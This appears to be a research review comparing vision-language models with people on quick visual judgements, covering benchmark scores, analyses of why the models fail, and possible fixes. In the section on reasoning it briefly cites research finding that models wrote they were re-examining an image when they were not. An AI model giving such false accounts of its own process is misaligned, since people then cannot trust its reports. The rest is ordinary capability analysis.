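The questions fall into four domains. Temporal and causal dynamics (134 questions) covers what has just happened, what is causing it or what comes next, such as what a fish will hit if it keeps swimming the same way. Physical and spatial logic (176) includes judging how many white-haired people could touch a lamp post without moving. Social understanding (110) includes predicting which customer an ice-cream seller will serve next. Abstract and contextual inference (102) involves patterns and imagined changes, such as whether the letter T would land on a stop sign if it fell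 straight down from a Wal-Mart sign.

Twenty people and 25 models answered in their own words. Claude Opus 5 marked the answers against a list of required points, without seeing the pictures. The choice of judge hardly matters, since two judges from other companies each agreed with Claude Opus 5 on more than 95 per cent of the answers they re-marked and ranked the models in the same order.

| Percentage correct | All | Temporal | Physical | Social | Abstract | Images | Clips |
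|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 97.0 | 94.9 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6 | 55.2 | 45.8 | 36.4 | 47.4 | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 34.8 | 55.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 43.3 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 48.4 | 47.2 | 34.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 41.1 | 34.2 | 44.1 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
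| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37.4 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 25.8 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.0 | 38.1 | 35.2 | 21.0 | 34.7 | 38.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no pictures | 6.6 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 11.7 |

Scale Labs, which publishes the test's leaderboard, has since ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, at 55.4 per cent. The margin of error is about four points either way, so Argon and Astra are level.

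The bottom row tests whether models can guess the answers from the wording alone. Without the pictures, Astra answered only four of the 522 questions correctly on all three attempts. The questions it occasionally got right mostly had two possible answers. For instance, it correctly guessed which side of a man a puck had passed on, but got the same question wrong three times when it could see the clip.

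The human score probably overstates people's ability a little, because a question was included only if the reviewers had all agreed on its answer. That can't explain much of the gap, since clearer questions should help models too. People also got 85.7 per cent right on the 63 questions they were unsure about. Humanity's Sixth Sense is the fairer measure of how far behind models are, because its rules for including questions didn't consider how models did on them, whereas HumanSightBench left out questions that models had mastered.

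### Wrong about size, direction and depth

Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 assign a main cause to each of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. It attributed 53 per cent to perception errors, such as misreading something visible, 41 per cent to faulty inference about things the scene only implied, and 5 per cent to drawing the wrong conclusion from correct facts.

| Cause of failure | Images (%) | Clips (%) |
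|---|---|---|
| Misread which way something faced | 18.2 | 5.1 |
| Mistook an object, person or role | 17.7 | 22.2 |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 15.8 | 8.2 |
| Missed the decisive cue | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| Took overlap in the picture for contact or alignment in space | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| Misread something invisible, such as weight or tension | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Misread motion or the order of events | 3.8 | 12.4 |
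| Misjudged a line of sight | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Misread intent, feeling or relationship | 0.3 | 8.9 |
| Everything else | 3.9 | 2.8 |

These labels are rough. The labelling model was given the question, the reference answer and the wrong answer, but apparently not the picture, so it could detect that a model had picked the wrong man but not why. The division between perception and inference is also debatable. Guo and colleagues count a missed cue as a failure of inference, yet the cue is often in plain sight. If missed cues counted as perception failures, perception would account for about three-quarters of the total. Models seem to have failed mostly by misperceiving, even though the reviewers removed questions that tested only perception.

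In one picture, a diver is swimming to the right with a black fish behind him, and Astra answered that the diver had a clear view of the fish. In another, horses are pulling a plough with taut, straight chains, which Astra described as drooping. A third picture shows a robot upside down with its wheels in the air. When asked what the robot needed before it could move by itself, GPT-6 Sol suggested power and a program, but not turning it over.

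The causes of failure depended heavily on the type of question. Misjudging size accounted for 62 per cent of failures on questions about whether something would fit, and misreading which way something faced accounted for 42 per cent on questions about where it was heading. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80 per cent of those models failed for the same reason. A majority vote among models would therefore remove fewer mistakes than it would if they failed independently.

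### More reasoning and closer looking

Developers can set how much a model reasons before it answers. Raising Astra from its lowest setting to its highest improved its score by 8 to 16 points, depending on the domain, or about 11 points overall if each question counts equally. Its score did not improve on questions about what a person or object could reach. On questions about past events, its score fell by 14 points between two of the higher settings, but that is a difference of only seven answers out of 50, with one attempt per question, so it could be luck.

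The three models in that experiment had different strengths. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 answered around 60 per cent of the questions about reach correctly, while Astra answered 22 per cent. But combining them by using the best model and setting for each of the test's 11 subdomains would have raised the score only to about 55 per cent. Even that figure is inflated, because choosing the best after seeing the results rewards luck.

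Tools helped more. Guo and colleagues reran 388 of the questions with software that let a model crop and enlarge pictures, extract frames from clips and run its own code. Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8 to 51.3 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2 to 57.7. Astra, which used the tools far less, rose from 54.4 to 59.3, the highest score in the paper. The forecast sets no time limit for machines, so these scores count, but they are still more than 30 points below the human score.

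One success was a question about which team had probably won a rugby match, based on a clip of the end of the game. Without tools, Opus 5 chose the wrong team on all three attempts. With tools, it took 121 steps, enlarged the players after the final whistle, and found the team in white with their arms in the air. A person would only need to glance at the celebrations once they came on screen.

Looking more closely did not help the models judge depth. Across all the models given tools, missed cues fell from 154 to 110, but cases where a model mistook overlap for alignment only fell from 102 to 101. One question was where a hanging light bulb would land if it fell, relative to a bald man in the picture. Without tools, Opus 5 correctly said it would land behind him. With tools, it measured the bulb's position in pixels and drew a vertical line down the picture. The line didn't show how far away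 the bulb and the man were, but Opus 5 concluded from it that the bulb would hit his head.

### How many of the questions take a second?

Guo and colleagues meant to test fast judgements, but they don't report how long their participants took. None of their 234 questions about clips belongs in a test of quick visual tasks, because even the shortest clips run for a few seconds. Half the clips last more than 76 seconds, and a quarter last more than five minutes.

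Some of the remaining 288 questions, which are about images, are also slow to answer. One requires people to find a doodle beneath the tenth picture on a sheet, match its pose to one of the ten and work out what the figure is checking. Another requires them to imagine a child turning 90 degrees to the right and decide which side of a woman, if any, the child would then face. People could probably answer the questions about the diver and the robot in under a second if they had already read them.

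Astra probably fails quick image questions at well above the human rate, though the share it fails is unknown. It scored 55.6 per cent on the image questions overall. If half of them were quick and Astra got all of those right, it would have to fail 89 per cent of the rest, which seems too lopsided to be true. If only a third were quick, it would have to fail two-thirds of the rest, which is easier to believe. Several of the mistakes that Guo and colleagues published are on questions that look quick, which suggests that Astra's failures are not all on slow ones. But the team chose which mistakes to publish, so the examples don't show how often Astra fails quick questions.

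The test also can't show how well a model reads a face at a glance, which many people would expect to be among the quickest judgements. Of the 51 questions about what someone believes, wants or feels, 46 use clips and only five use photographs, which is too few to tell.

### Shapes, lines and letters

Tests of pure perception cover what Guo and colleagues' reviewers excluded. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) draws on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development for its 388 questions of 22 types. One type involves counting the blocks in a three-dimensional stack. Adults scored 94.1 per cent overall. When the test launched in January 2026, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent.

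| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a flat pattern | 100 | 52.5 | 32.5 |
| Match an object to its shadow | 100 | 54.4 | 21.7 |
| Count identical patterns | 92.7 | 61.4 | 25.7 |
| Find the one that differs | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 |
| Find the two that match | 80 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| Connect lines to their ends | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |

The Decoder reports that the best model scored 20.5 per cent on the blocks, while adults got everything right. Models were also inconsistent on tasks that look alike. Gemini scored 13.2 per cent at connecting lines but 83.3 per cent on another type of question that also involves following lines through crossings. Most models scored zero on that second type.

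In Chen and colleagues' comparison with children, Gemini scored higher than three-year-olds and about 20 points lower than six-year-olds. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that even three-year-olds solve these tasks effortlessly. The children's results show that the tasks need no schooling, but not that they are quick, and many surely aren't. Finding one odd shape in a crowded picture means checking shape after shape, and a child who can trace a tangled line to its end may need half a minute.

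Kanade and Ganu (2025) used software to produce the 1,758 images and 2,612 questions in *Do You See Me*, which let them adjust the difficulty. One of the seven types of question asks which of four groups of shapes matches a given group, when the other three have been slightly turned, stretched or resized. Seven people averaged 96.5 per cent after some practice, while the best model averaged about 50.

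This test has adjustable difficulty, and its results at each level are more informative about quick tasks than its averages. On matching groups of shapes, commercial models were 12 points behind people on the questions that people rated easy, but 45 points behind on the hard ones. People are most likely to answer the easy questions within a second, so the gap on quick tasks may be much smaller than the overall gap. Letters were an exception, since models read none of them correctly once the difficulty reached medium, while people still read most of them.

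Kanade and Ganu set the range of difficulty by finding the point where OpenAI's GPT-4o began to fail often, so a score near 50 per cent partly reflects that choice. Some of the harder settings also fall outside the forecast, because a picture can contain seven kinds of shape with up to ten copies of each, and people need far more than a second to count them.

Both tests' launch scores are out of date. Do You See Me tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and models of similar age, and even the models BabyVision tested are several releases old. Scores on a visual test can rise a lot from one model to the next: on Humanity's Sixth Sense, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30 per cent and its successor Astra scored 53.6. The launch scores are evidence of which tasks were hard for the models tested, but they probably understate how well current models do.

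### Pictures that mislead people too

*BLINK-Twice* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), named after the earlier BLINK test, contains 345 misleading pictures of seven kinds, including reflections, paintings that look three-dimensional, and golf balls so close to the camera that they seem huge. In one photograph, a man seems to have an enormous afro, but the hair is the leaves of a tree behind him.

Ye and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions about the pictures, usually one of each kind per picture. They also used GPT-4o to edit some pictures so that the correct answers were reversed. If a pair of hands only seemed to hold a hamburger in the original, for example, they held a real one in the edited version. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at launch:

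| What the model must get right | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 50% | 66.7% |
| Both questions about a picture | 25% | 47.0% |
| All four questions about a picture and its edited version | 6.25% | 26.9% |

The stricter measures are useful because a model can score well on half the questions by favouring one answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 68 per cent of the questions whose answer was no, but on 13 per cent of those whose answer was yes.

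This result is hard to apply to the forecast because the main results compare models only with one another. The test uses these pictures because they mislead at first look. Someone who had one second might well see the afro too, and notice the tree only on looking again. If most people answer a question wrongly after a second, it isn't a quick visual task, and a machine can match people without getting it right. The pictures that qualify are those where most people see past the illusion within a second, and identifying them requires showing the pictures to people for that long and recording their answers.

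### A map of quick visual tasks

The table combines these results with the earlier ones. "Reached" means a model is within about two points of the human score, "near" means it trails by no more than about 20, and "distant" means the gap is wider. A dash means the source gives no comparable score. The "Timed?" column shows whether researchers measured how long people needed.

| Task | People (%) | Model (%) | Parity | Timed? | Source |
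|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object in plain view | 99, best person | 98.0 (2022) | Reached | On similar pictures | Shankar and colleagues; Vasudevan and colleagues |
| Name an object at an odd angle | Nearly 100 | 78 to 97 (CLIP) | Near | Yes | Mayo and colleagues |
| Count separate shapes | 97 | 100 (o3 with tools) | Reached | Yes | Budny and colleagues |
| Count things in photographs | 100, by selection | 27.5 (GPT-6 Astra) | Distant | No | Su and colleagues |
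| Complete a simple pattern | 100 | 62.5 (Doubao-1.8) | Distant | No | Chen and colleagues |
| Judge fit, reach and depth | 94.9 | 53.6 (GPT-6 Astra) | Distant | No | Guo and colleagues |
| Tell what just happened or comes next | 97.0 | 58.2 (GPT-6 Astra) | Distant | No | Guo and colleagues |
| Read roles and intentions | 89.1 | 46.1 (GPT-6 Astra) | Distant on clips, unknown on photographs | No | Guo and colleagues |
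| See through a misleading picture | – | 66.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Unknown | No | Ye and colleagues |
| Read a short printed word | – | – | Unknown | No | – |
| Recognise the kind of scene | – | – | Unknown, probably reached | People only | Fei-Fei and colleagues |
| Follow a movement that lasts under a second | – | – | Unknown | No | – |

In the table, machines are at or near parity only on the tasks where researchers timed people. This is mostly a historical coincidence, since laboratories have long studied how fast people name and count things. But every "distant" rating compares machines with people who could take their time. If people had only a second, they would make more mistakes, so some of those gaps would shrink, and some of the questions would drop out of the comparison.

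The counting rows show that performance can vary widely within a broad category. A model with tools can count eight separate shapes on a plain background perfectly, and the smaller numbers that people can count in under a second should be easier. Counting is harder in photographs, where objects overlap, vary in size and blend into the background. Su and colleagues had already removed questions that models could do, so Astra's true score on quick counting in ordinary photographs must be above 27.5 per cent, but how far above is unknown.

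Roboflow's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026) supports the same general order. On the software company's own test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 at identifying things, 71.6 at counting and 72.6 at reading text. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 81.3, 46.0 and 58.6. The test has no human baseline, and its reading questions may require reading much more than a short word, so these figures can't fill the table's gaps.

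The last row has the fewest entries. People notice a wink, a stumble or a ball changing direction in a fraction of a second, so these are all quick visual tasks. Guo and colleagues gave most models two frames for each second of video, so those models would have received only two still pictures from a one-second clip, and a wink could easily fall between them.

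## Why do models miss what people see at a glance, and could that be fixed soon?

A model receives the whole of a still picture, so missing frames can't explain its failures there. Some researchers blame the part of the model that processes the image, and others blame the part that writes the answer or the way developers train both. Each explanation suggests a different fix, and some fixes are much closer to ready than others.

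### From pixels to a word

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to the field, divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) drew 1,800 pictures of two bent lines and asked four such models, all leading at the time, whether the lines crossed zero, one or two times. The models averaged 57 per cent correct, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

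A typical model answers this question in five steps:

1. Software resizes the picture and cuts it into small squares called patches. If the picture is 336 pixels wide and high and each patch is 14 pixels across, there are 24 × 24 = 576 patches.
2. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its layers combine information from different patches, so the vector for one patch also reflects what surrounds it.
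3. A small network called a projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) notes that the projector is usually a single layer.
4. The language model takes in the image vectors and the words of the question, and runs them all through its own layers.
5. The last layer gives a probability for every token the model could write next. The model picks one, such as "1", adds it to the input, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

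Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Blink*, set out the same sequence in symbols. In words, it comes to:

image vectors = projector(encoder(image))

next-token probabilities = language model(image vectors, question)

The question appears only in the second line, so the encoder produces the same vectors whether the user asks about crossings or colours. Researchers call this design late fusion.

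Information about the crossing could be lost at any of these steps. The thinner lines in the test are 0.5 per cent of the picture's width, so they are about 1.7 pixels thick in a picture 336 pixels wide. If resizing blurs a narrow gap into a crossing, no later step can recover the gap. The encoder might also give a near miss and a crossing almost the same vector, or the language model might receive everything it needs and still write the wrong number.

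### Detail lost before the language model

Many models use CLIP or a similar network as their encoder. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, so its training didn't reward keeping details that captions leave out. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) cites work by Tong and colleagues, who found pairs of visibly different pictures that CLIP confuses. A language model that receives nearly identical vectors for two pictures will struggle to tell them apart, however capable it is.

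The obvious remedy is higher resolution, but it requires much more computation. Doubling a picture's width and height raises the number of patches from 576 to 2,304. Each layer compares every patch with every other, so the number of comparisons rises sixteenfold.

Feng and colleagues tried to add detail only where it was needed. Their method gives extra vectors to the region that the language model is weighting most heavily, and drops them when the model's attention moves elsewhere. On LLaVA-1.5, an old open model, this raised the score for judging position from 128 to 138 out of 200 and the score for counting from 155 to 160. On a broader test of questions about photographs, the score rose by only 0.05 points.

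More detail can also make models perform worse. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on pictures with hidden content, such as a shape that people notice when they step back. Models found it only after software shrank the picture. At full size, hundreds of nearly identical vectors for the background obscured the hidden content.

In the test with crossing lines, models did about equally well on pictures 384, 768 and 1,152 pixels wide. Resolution is a poor explanation for why models misjudge two large shapes on a white page, though it surely matters when the important detail is tiny, as with a distant sign.

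### Information that the language model doesn't use

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues looked for the missing information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results. If a probe this simple can find the answer, the vector must contain it in an accessible form. They trained probes on the image vectors of two small open models, using 4,410 labelled pictures of crossing lines. On new pictures, the probes were right at least 99.4 per cent of the time, before and after the projector. The complete models scored 33 and 38 per cent, about the same as guessing.

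The researchers' probes found the answer in the encoders' vectors, even though the encoders had produced those vectors without the question. This counts against late fusion as the explanation, at least for these two models. The researchers had suspected late fusion because an encoder that doesn't have the question can't focus on the part of the picture that matters.

The comparison slightly favours the probes, though, because they were trained on thousands of examples of exactly this task, and the models probably had no such training.

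In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared models with their encoders on six tasks, including judging depth and finding matching points in two pictures. The models often scored near chance even though their encoders had the right information. Probes they trained at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder, so the information wasn't being lost along the way. Adjusting the prompt helped only slightly. They then trained each part of the model separately on the tasks, and training the language model helped most. This fits the idea that the language model neglects visual information, but it would also fit a lack of practice at these tasks.

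Models seem to make these mistakes partly because they answer from expectation instead of from the picture. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested ten models on pictures such as one of a blue banana. Models that answered "yellow" had encoded the blue as strongly as models that answered correctly. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), many models gave the same answer about an optical illusion even after an edit to the picture had changed the correct answer.

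*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six models on 83 samples, which the researchers chose because altering the picture barely affected one model's output. Probes on the models' encoders distinguished the altered pictures from the originals 72 to 79 per cent of the time. The paper subtracts the share of answers that changed from the probes' accuracy and reports a gap of 66 to 71 percentage points. That exaggerates the failure, because a probe would get about half right by guessing, and altering a picture doesn't always change the correct answer.

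### Models do better with things they can name

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests that language models leave visual information unused because they depend on having names for what they see. Models were much better at matching shapes, faces and parts of objects when these had familiar names. Without a name, they fell back on unreliable descriptions, whereas a person can compare two odd shapes just by looking from one to the other.

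Levental's experiment shows how large the difference can be. He made 15 grids of 225 cells and drew each grid twice, once with "#" for a filled cell and "." for an empty one, and once with black and white squares. Both versions were images, so both went through the encoder. The models had to copy out each grid. F1, the measure in the table, combines the share of cells the model marked as filled that were right with the share of filled cells it found.

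| Model | F1, symbols | F1, squares |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 |

With the squares, Claude marked about 45 cells per grid when 60 were filled. Marking 45 cells at random would have given an F1 of about 23, so Claude had located very little. Levental ran each condition only once, through public chat sites, and copying 225 cells takes a person far longer than a second. Still, the two versions contained the same information, and the models used it much better when it looked like text.

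### Shifting the balance towards the picture

*The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models depend on fine detail in words and in images. The researchers removed this detail by sorting a model's internal vectors into 256 groups and replacing each vector with its group's average. They tested seven models on six of BLINK's tasks. Averaging the image vectors lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average, though two models improved slightly. Averaging the vectors for the text that follows the image lowered accuracy by 25.9 points.

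That text included the question and the answer options, so damaging it was bound to hurt performance. The researchers therefore claim only that models depend more on the text, not that language is harmful. The small loss from rounding the images is more revealing. In an exploratory test, rounding lowered performance by 22 points at the encoder's output but by only 2 points at the language model's sixteenth layer. Either the model had already extracted what it needed by then, or it had stopped using the detail.

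The team turned the measurement into a remedy that requires no retraining. The model processes each question twice, once normally and once with its text vectors partly rounded. Each possible answer then gets a new score:

new score = normal score + (normal score − rounded score)

Suppose "left" scores 2.2 normally and 2.4 with rounding, while "right" scores 2.0 and 1.0. The normal model would answer "left". The new scores are 2.0 for "left" and 3.0 for "right", so the answer changes to "right". The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the same setting for every task.

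| Task | Normal accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fake image | 47.7 | +7.6 |
| Judge which pictures look alike | 76.3 | +8.9 |
| Match art styles | 55.6 | +6.8 |
| Count | 66.7 | +0.8 |
| Judge depth | 79.0 | −2.4 |
| Judge spatial relations | 88.8 | −2.1 |

The mean gain was 3.3 points. The largest gain for any model on one task was 16.9 points, but that came from choosing the best setting after seeing the results. Counting, depth and spatial relations are the closest of these tasks to quick visual tasks, and the score on each changed by only one to three questions.

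*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, 2026) describes another method that needs no retraining. It masks everything in the picture except the parts the model's deeper layers attend to, which improved accuracy in four families of models. Methods like these are easy to add, but they can only recover information the model has already picked out.

### What captions leave out

If language models neglect visual detail, their training may be the reason. Captions rarely mention the obvious, so a model can learn to predict them well without learning to judge distance. *VIVAS* (2026) argues more generally that models trained only to produce the right text tend to discard visual details that the text doesn't require. It proposes training models to predict visual content as well as words.

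Models' answers about unfamiliar pictures can also be skewed by familiar ones. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five overlapping circles, it answered "5" over 99 per cent of the time. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute this to the Olympic logo, which has five interlocking rings. Models were about twice as good at counting the rows and columns of a grid when each cell contained a word, perhaps because most tables in documents contain text.

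Developers can fill some of these gaps with computer-generated scenes, because the software that draws a scene has the exact position of every object and can supply answers about distance, size and overlap. But a model trained on tidy artificial rooms may not do as well in a real kitchen.

Video also provides information that captions omit. When a cup slides behind a jug and comes out the other side, the video shows that the jug is nearer, without a written description. In *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures* (2025), Thomas Serre of Brown University describes training a small network on video showing smoothly changing views of about 60 kinds of everyday object. When the network was trained to predict the next frame, it came to rely on object parts more similar to those people rely on, and its accuracy on ImageNet also improved. Training it to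 fill in randomly hidden patches of the video did not have this effect.

Serre called the results very preliminary because they came from a single network. The networks trained to predict frames were also only moderately good at judging which of two objects was closer. He suspects that learning from video is too passive, and that a network may have to move through a scene, or simulate doing so, to learn how it looks from other viewpoints. Robots could supply such data, but far more slowly than the internet supplies photographs.

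### One look, many words

A standard model computes its image vectors once. It can reuse them for every word it writes, but it can't compute new ones based on the question. A person unsure whether two lines cross looks again at the place where they come close.

In early tests, extra reasoning in words didn't help models with the crossing lines. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85 per cent and its reasoning version 78. Qwen2-VL, an open model, scored 65 per cent and its reasoning counterpart 37. Reasoning does help newer models. It improved GPT-6 Astra's results on Humanity's Sixth Sense, though not on questions about reach.

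A model's written reasoning is also weak evidence that it has looked at anything. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites research in which models wrote that they were re-examining an image when they weren't, and other research in which they described images that weren't there.

A model gets a real second look when it uses a tool to crop and enlarge part of a picture, because the encoder then processes new pixels and produces new vectors. This is why cropping helped models find cues they had missed in Humanity's Sixth Sense. But a bad tool can lower scores. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on Blind (test)*, a page that collects published scores, lists 73 per cent for crossing lines without tools, 33.3 with a method called SketchPad and 90.5 with one called SEVEX. On overlapping shapes, the scores were 50.4, 16.3 and 52.4, in the same order. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that the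 choice of tool matters as much as having one.

Some developers hope that models will reason with pictures they generate themselves. To decide whether a sofa would fit through a door, a model could draw the sofa in the doorway and inspect the result. This would help with changes that are hard to put into words, such as rotations, but if the model had misjudged the sofa's size, the drawing would contain the same mistake.

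### Practice with an answer key

Models may fail at quick visual tasks mainly because developers have rarely trained them on those tasks. The natural remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This has worked very well for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Many visual questions are just as easy to check if the pictures come from software or depth sensors. Training costs more when a panel of viewers has to supply the answers, but it is still feasible.

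Recent gains have been large but uneven. The table shows the accuracy that Qwen, Alibaba's model-building team, reports on the plain drawings from *Vision language models are blind* and on BabyVision, the test based on children's exercises. Qwen lists two BabyVision scores for its newest model, apparently from different settings.

| Model | Plain drawings (%) | BabyVision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75.8 | 20.9 |
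| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.5 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.5 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.9 | 44.6 and 34.8 |

The error rate on the plain drawings was 3.1 per cent for Qwen's newer model, down from 20.5 per cent for the older one. The newer model also did much better on BabyVision, but still scored about 50 points below adults. Alibaba Cloud reports scores of 52.3 and 43.3 per cent for a much larger model in the same series, which is only somewhat better. Although both tests involve following lines and comparing simple shapes, near-perfect results on one evidently don't guarantee good results on the other.

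Qwen credits larger-scale reinforcement learning for part of the improvement, but it also changed the model's architecture and its training on images. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much reinforcement learning contributed, or whether it helped on tasks that Qwen hadn't trained the model to do. A proper test would train a model on some categories of quick visual task and measure the change on the others.

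Studies of ordinary fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on labelled examples, give some idea of what to expect. *VLMs Need Words* found that training on a specific task generalised well and improved real visual comparison. The probes for touching circles also worked on circles farther apart when trained on circles that nearly touched, but those trained on circles farther apart did poorly on close ones.

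Serre's results are more discouraging. His team showed more than 300 image-recognition networks a scene with a camera and a red ball and asked whether the camera could "see" the ball. People were right almost 90 per cent of the time, while most networks were near chance. After fine-tuning, several matched or beat people. The researchers then built a simpler sequence in which the ball gradually passed behind a single object, such as a laptop, and came out again. The networks fell back to chance. They were still correctly using the camera and the ball, but hadn't learned to tell whether something stood between them.

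### Which repairs are close

Developers already know how to raise resolution, add cropping tools, generate artificial scenes and train on questions with checkable answers. They mainly need time, computing power and a reason to do so. On the plain drawings, the best model scored 78 per cent in 2024, and Qwen3.5 reached about 97 per cent less than two years later. Once someone has described a failure precisely enough to generate examples of it, developers can probably fix it within a year or two.

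Failures that involve depth and viewpoint look harder to fix. Cropping doesn't fix them, and the decoding method Paruchuri and colleagues tried slightly lowered the score for depth. More three-dimensional training data might be enough, and collecting it is ordinary engineering. But if fine-tuned networks usually behave like Serre's, developers would have to train for each variation separately, which they can't do for tasks nobody has listed. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that training carries over to new kinds of visual task, but training that reliably did so would bring the date forward a great deal.

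### The case for new architectures

Some researchers doubt that more data and practice will be enough. Nearly all current models use transformers, which compare every patch or word with every other. Serre argues that transformers won't be the final architecture and that networks with feedback loops, like those in the visual cortex, are a promising alternative for visual reasoning. He also found that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, the similarity between the parts of the picture they relied on and the parts people use rose and then fell. Networks that reach the right answer from the wrong parts of a picture may fail when the background changes.

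Serre's own experiments provide much of the support for the opposing view. When his team trained networks to rely on the same parts of pictures as people, the training worked for every architecture they tried and usually raised accuracy slightly. He concluded that the mismatch probably comes from data and training rather than architecture. His students also raised the ImageNet accuracy of a network design older than AlexNet from about 40 per cent to about 75 per cent by adding modern training techniques and more filters. Serre cut the part of his talk about feedback networks for lack of time, so his best evidence for them may not be in the talk.

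A more modest proposal is to change how images enter the language model. Developers have often attached an image encoder to a language model already trained on text. Qwen instead trained Qwen3.5 on images and text together, a method it calls early fusion, and reports that the model beats its earlier vision models. Other developers have removed the separate encoder, so one network processes both image patches and words.

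*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) tested what models lose without a visual encoder. It measured how much worse a model predicted the accompanying text when a blank image replaced the real one, and then when the image's patches were in the wrong order. The second measurement isolates the use of layout, meaning where things are in the picture. Almost all of the encoder's advantage was in layout, especially for reading text. Models without an encoder started with almost no information about layout and acquired it slowly during training, so removing the encoder doesn't by itself teach a model where things are. Larger models acquired no more of this information than smaller ones on five of the six types of image tested. Longer training did help, and some publicly released models without encoders have learned to use layout, so fixing this weakness, at least, doesn't seem to require a new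 architecture.

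## How much harder is it to match people on all quick tasks than on most?

A forecaster could be confident about each kind of quick visual task and still expect machines to fall short on at least one. Suppose a list has 50 categories, and each has a 95 per cent chance of reaching parity by some particular year. If the categories are independent, the chance that all of them reach it is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

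or about 8 per cent. Machines would still match people in 47 or 48 of the categories on average, so success on most of them would be almost certain.

If the categories all succeed or fail together, the chance of succeeding in all 50 is 95 per cent. It can't be higher, because the chance of succeeding in every category never exceeds the chance of succeeding in the hardest one. If one category had only an even chance of success, the chance for all 50 would be at most 50 per cent, even if the other 49 were certain.

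Between these extremes, one obstacle, such as poor depth perception, might hold back several categories. The table assumes that each obstacle has a 95 per cent chance of being overcome by the chosen year, independently of the others.

| Separate obstacles behind the 50 categories | Chance that all 50 reach parity |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8% |
| 25 | 28% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 1 | 95% |

Matching people on all quick tasks can take many years longer than matching them on most. Suppose, for illustration, that each obstacle's chance of remaining unsolved halves every two years. With 50 independent obstacles, an even chance of solving them all requires a 98.6 per cent chance of solving each one. Going from an even chance for each to 98.6 per cent takes a little over five halvings, or about ten years. With ten obstacles, reaching an even chance of solving them all takes about six years from the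 same starting point.

Guo and colleagues found that models tend to fail a question for the same reason. This mostly suggests that five rival developers don't provide five independent chances of overcoming a shared weakness. It supports the bottom of the table less than it seems to, because whether progress in one category brings progress in another depends on whether the same weakness lies behind both.

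Fixing one weakness can improve a model on more than one kind of question. In Guo and colleagues' analysis, misjudged size or fit caused most failures both on questions about whether an action was feasible and on questions about what someone could reach. A model that judged size well should improve at both, but it would gain little on questions about what was making something happen, where the most common problem was a missed cue.

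Scores from successive models also suggest that much of the progress is shared across domains. GPT-6.1 Sol beat GPT-6 Sol by between 11 and 17 points in each of the test's four domains, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat Opus 5 by at least ten in each. Progress was less even in the previous step of the Sol series, where abstract inference rose by eight points and social understanding fell by five, though the fall could be due to chance because the test has only 110 social questions.

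For categories on a published list, a handful of shared obstacles therefore seems more likely than 50 separate ones. This gives much less reason for optimism about unlisted categories, since one of them could easily have its own obstacle.

### Driverless cars in unusual situations

Driving shows that a machine can do better than people on average and still fail in particular situations. Drivers make many quick visual judgements, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step out or whether a row of cones closes the lane. By the end of June 2026, the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury.

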